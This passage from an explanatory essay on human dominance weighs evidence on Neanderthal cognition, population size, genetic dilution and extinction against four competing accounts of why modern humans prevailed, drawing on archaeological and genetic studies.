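Hallett and colleagues addressed this problem by repeatedly drawing samples with similar numbers of sites from each period, and they still found the expansion. The date of the main migration from Africa is also based on DNA evidence, which does not depend on finding every campsite. Archaeologists could easily miss early ropes or songs, but they are unlikely to miss a worldwide population of billions.

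### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest comparison we have. They lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago, and their brains were as large as those of modern humans. Their stone tools were also similar in complexity to those of modern humans before farming. Paige counted 9 to 13 steps in Neanderthal toolmaking (median 10.5) and 7 to 15 in that of these modern humans (median 10).

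This comparison used only 6 sequences from Neanderthals and their close relatives and 11 from modern humans. Paige also counted the types of stone technology at 122 sites and found a median of 6.5 types for Neanderthals and their relatives and 8 for modern humans. In the dissertation, Paige calls that difference insignificant but gives a p-value of 0.02, which is significant by the usual standard of 0.05. The evidence from tools therefore rules out a large difference in complexity but not a small one.

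Those who think Neanderthals were less intelligent often point to their longer, lower skulls. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the differences in brain anatomy are large enough to matter by comparing them with differences between two groups of living people, white Americans and Han Chinese. The two living groups differed more than Neanderthals and early modern humans did in 9 of 13 brain regions, according to IFLScience's *Neanderthals were likely just as smart as us*. Both living groups have language and foresight despite their differences, so the Neanderthal differences are poor evidence that Neanderthals lacked either ability. But the size of a region reveals little about how its neurons are connected, and a difference in the connections could have mattered.

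Genetic evidence for a large difference has weakened too. Researchers had proposed that a change in the gene *TKTL1* was a major reason why modern human brains differ from Neanderthal ones. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* identified 62 people in a British health database who carry the Neanderthal version and found that it had little effect on the shape of their frontal lobes or on their overall cognition. This does not settle the question, because it concerns only one gene and most of the women also had a modern copy.

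One population can completely replace another without a large difference in ability. Suppose two populations start at equal size, and one grows 2% faster per generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, the faster-growing one will make up 98% of the total. Its advantage could be better reasoning, but it could equally be warmer clothes, more children or friendlier neighbours.

Demographic explanations begin with the small Neanderthal population. Estimates collected in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* range from 5,000 to 150,000 individuals across the Neanderthals' whole territory. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that their range shrank and then expanded from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, which left the last Neanderthals genetically very similar.

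However, Neanderthals were not necessarily in decline before they went extinct. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes an analysis of DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before the extinction. The DNA showed almost no mating between close relatives, and Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said the population did not seem to be dying out. The population could still have had low genetic diversity, since people descended from the same small group can avoid mating with close relatives. The finding is evidence against inbreeding as the general cause of extinction, but it comes from a single region.

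Neanderthals may instead have disappeared by mixing with newcomers. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* models repeated small migrations by modern humans. In a simplified case, if newcomers replace 1% of the gene pool in each generation, about 5% of the original ancestry remains after 300 generations. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* reports that such mixing could have absorbed the Neanderthals within 10,000 years. If so, late Neanderthals should have had more and more modern human ancestry, but in 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found no sign of recent mixing of this kind in five of them.

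In the simulated histories of Europe in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large. If the simulations are right, we still need to explain why modern humans became so numerous, and the answer could be ability, culture or both.

*Chance* is the hardest explanation to test, because the Neanderthals died out only once. The first *Homo sapiens* migrations out of Africa provide some support for it, since the migrants left almost no lasting descendants while Neanderthals survived for about another 80,000 years. A species with a large, fixed advantage should have done better. Overall, research from 2025 and 2026 makes a big gap in intelligence less likely and gives more weight to population size, but it does not rule out a small cognitive advantage.

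### What skulls and tools leave out

A skull shows the brain's rough size and shape, but not what its owner could do. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml, similar to an ape's. Yet according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it had sophisticated tools. It may not have used fire. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* reports burning on only one of 3,155 bones of an extinct relative of elephants, and *Homo sapiens* probably burned that bone much later. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, about another recent species with a small brain, also cautions that brain size places only loose limits on what an extinct hominin could do.

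Tools are more informative about behaviour, but making one requires several abilities at once. A tool that takes ten steps to make could reflect better memory, more planning, more patient teachers or a longer tradition. For example, two estimates of when language arose use the same stones but differ by more than a million years. Key suggests that hominins may have needed language to learn to make handaxes, which would date language to about 1.8 million years ago, but also notes that linking complex language to cumulative culture would put it nearer 600,000 years ago.

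Other abilities leave even fainter traces. Ben‐Dor and Barkai say that researchers have no accepted way to measure cooperation in the distant past, and nobody can tell from a stone flake what its maker deduced or imagined. Simple tools don't show that an ability was missing, either, since the Tasmanians had a small toolkit and fully modern minds.

### How the four views fare

If greater general capacity explains dominance, larger brains should have brought better tools and a wider geographic range. The earlier part of the record fits this prediction fairly well. *Homo erectus* had a larger brain than its predecessors, made handaxes and left Africa, and a second period of brain growth began shortly before toolmaking became more complex. The prediction fails for the last 50,000 years, when modern humans overtook Neanderthals, whose brains were just as large, and then transformed the planet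 with slightly smaller brains. This is compatible with Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that greater capacity only started a cultural cycle.

If a single special ability explained human dominance, the archaeological record should show a sharp break, with many new behaviours appearing soon after one date. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that such a break occurred about 50,000 years ago, caused by a genetic change in the brain. Older beads, engravings and weapons count against that date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* instead connects deliberate teaching with the difficult tools of the period from about 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. This account fits the tools better, but Neanderthals would probably have had the ability to teach too, and it would have taken hundreds of thousands of years to produce dominance.

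If many abilities reinforced one another, progress should have sped up. Püschel and colleagues found that brain growth accelerated, which they regard as consistent with feedback between the brain and culture, language or social life. But this view does not easily explain the period between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, when toolmaking hardly became more complex and, according to Gingerich's analysis, brains hardly grew. Perhaps the links between abilities were still too weak, but if so, something else must have strengthened them.

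The cultural view predicts that dominance follows accumulated knowledge, not brain size. It explains the last 50,000 years best, because human range and numbers grew enormously while brains did not get bigger. But if Paige and Perreault's date is right, knowledge had been accumulating for about 550,000 years before the main spread from Africa, more than twice as long as people had had modern-sized brains. The delay therefore counts against cumulative culture as a sufficient cause at least as strongly as it counts against individual ability. Defenders of the cultural view need some further reason for the delay. One possibility is that groups were too small and scattered to keep what they learned, but researchers dispute the effect of population size.
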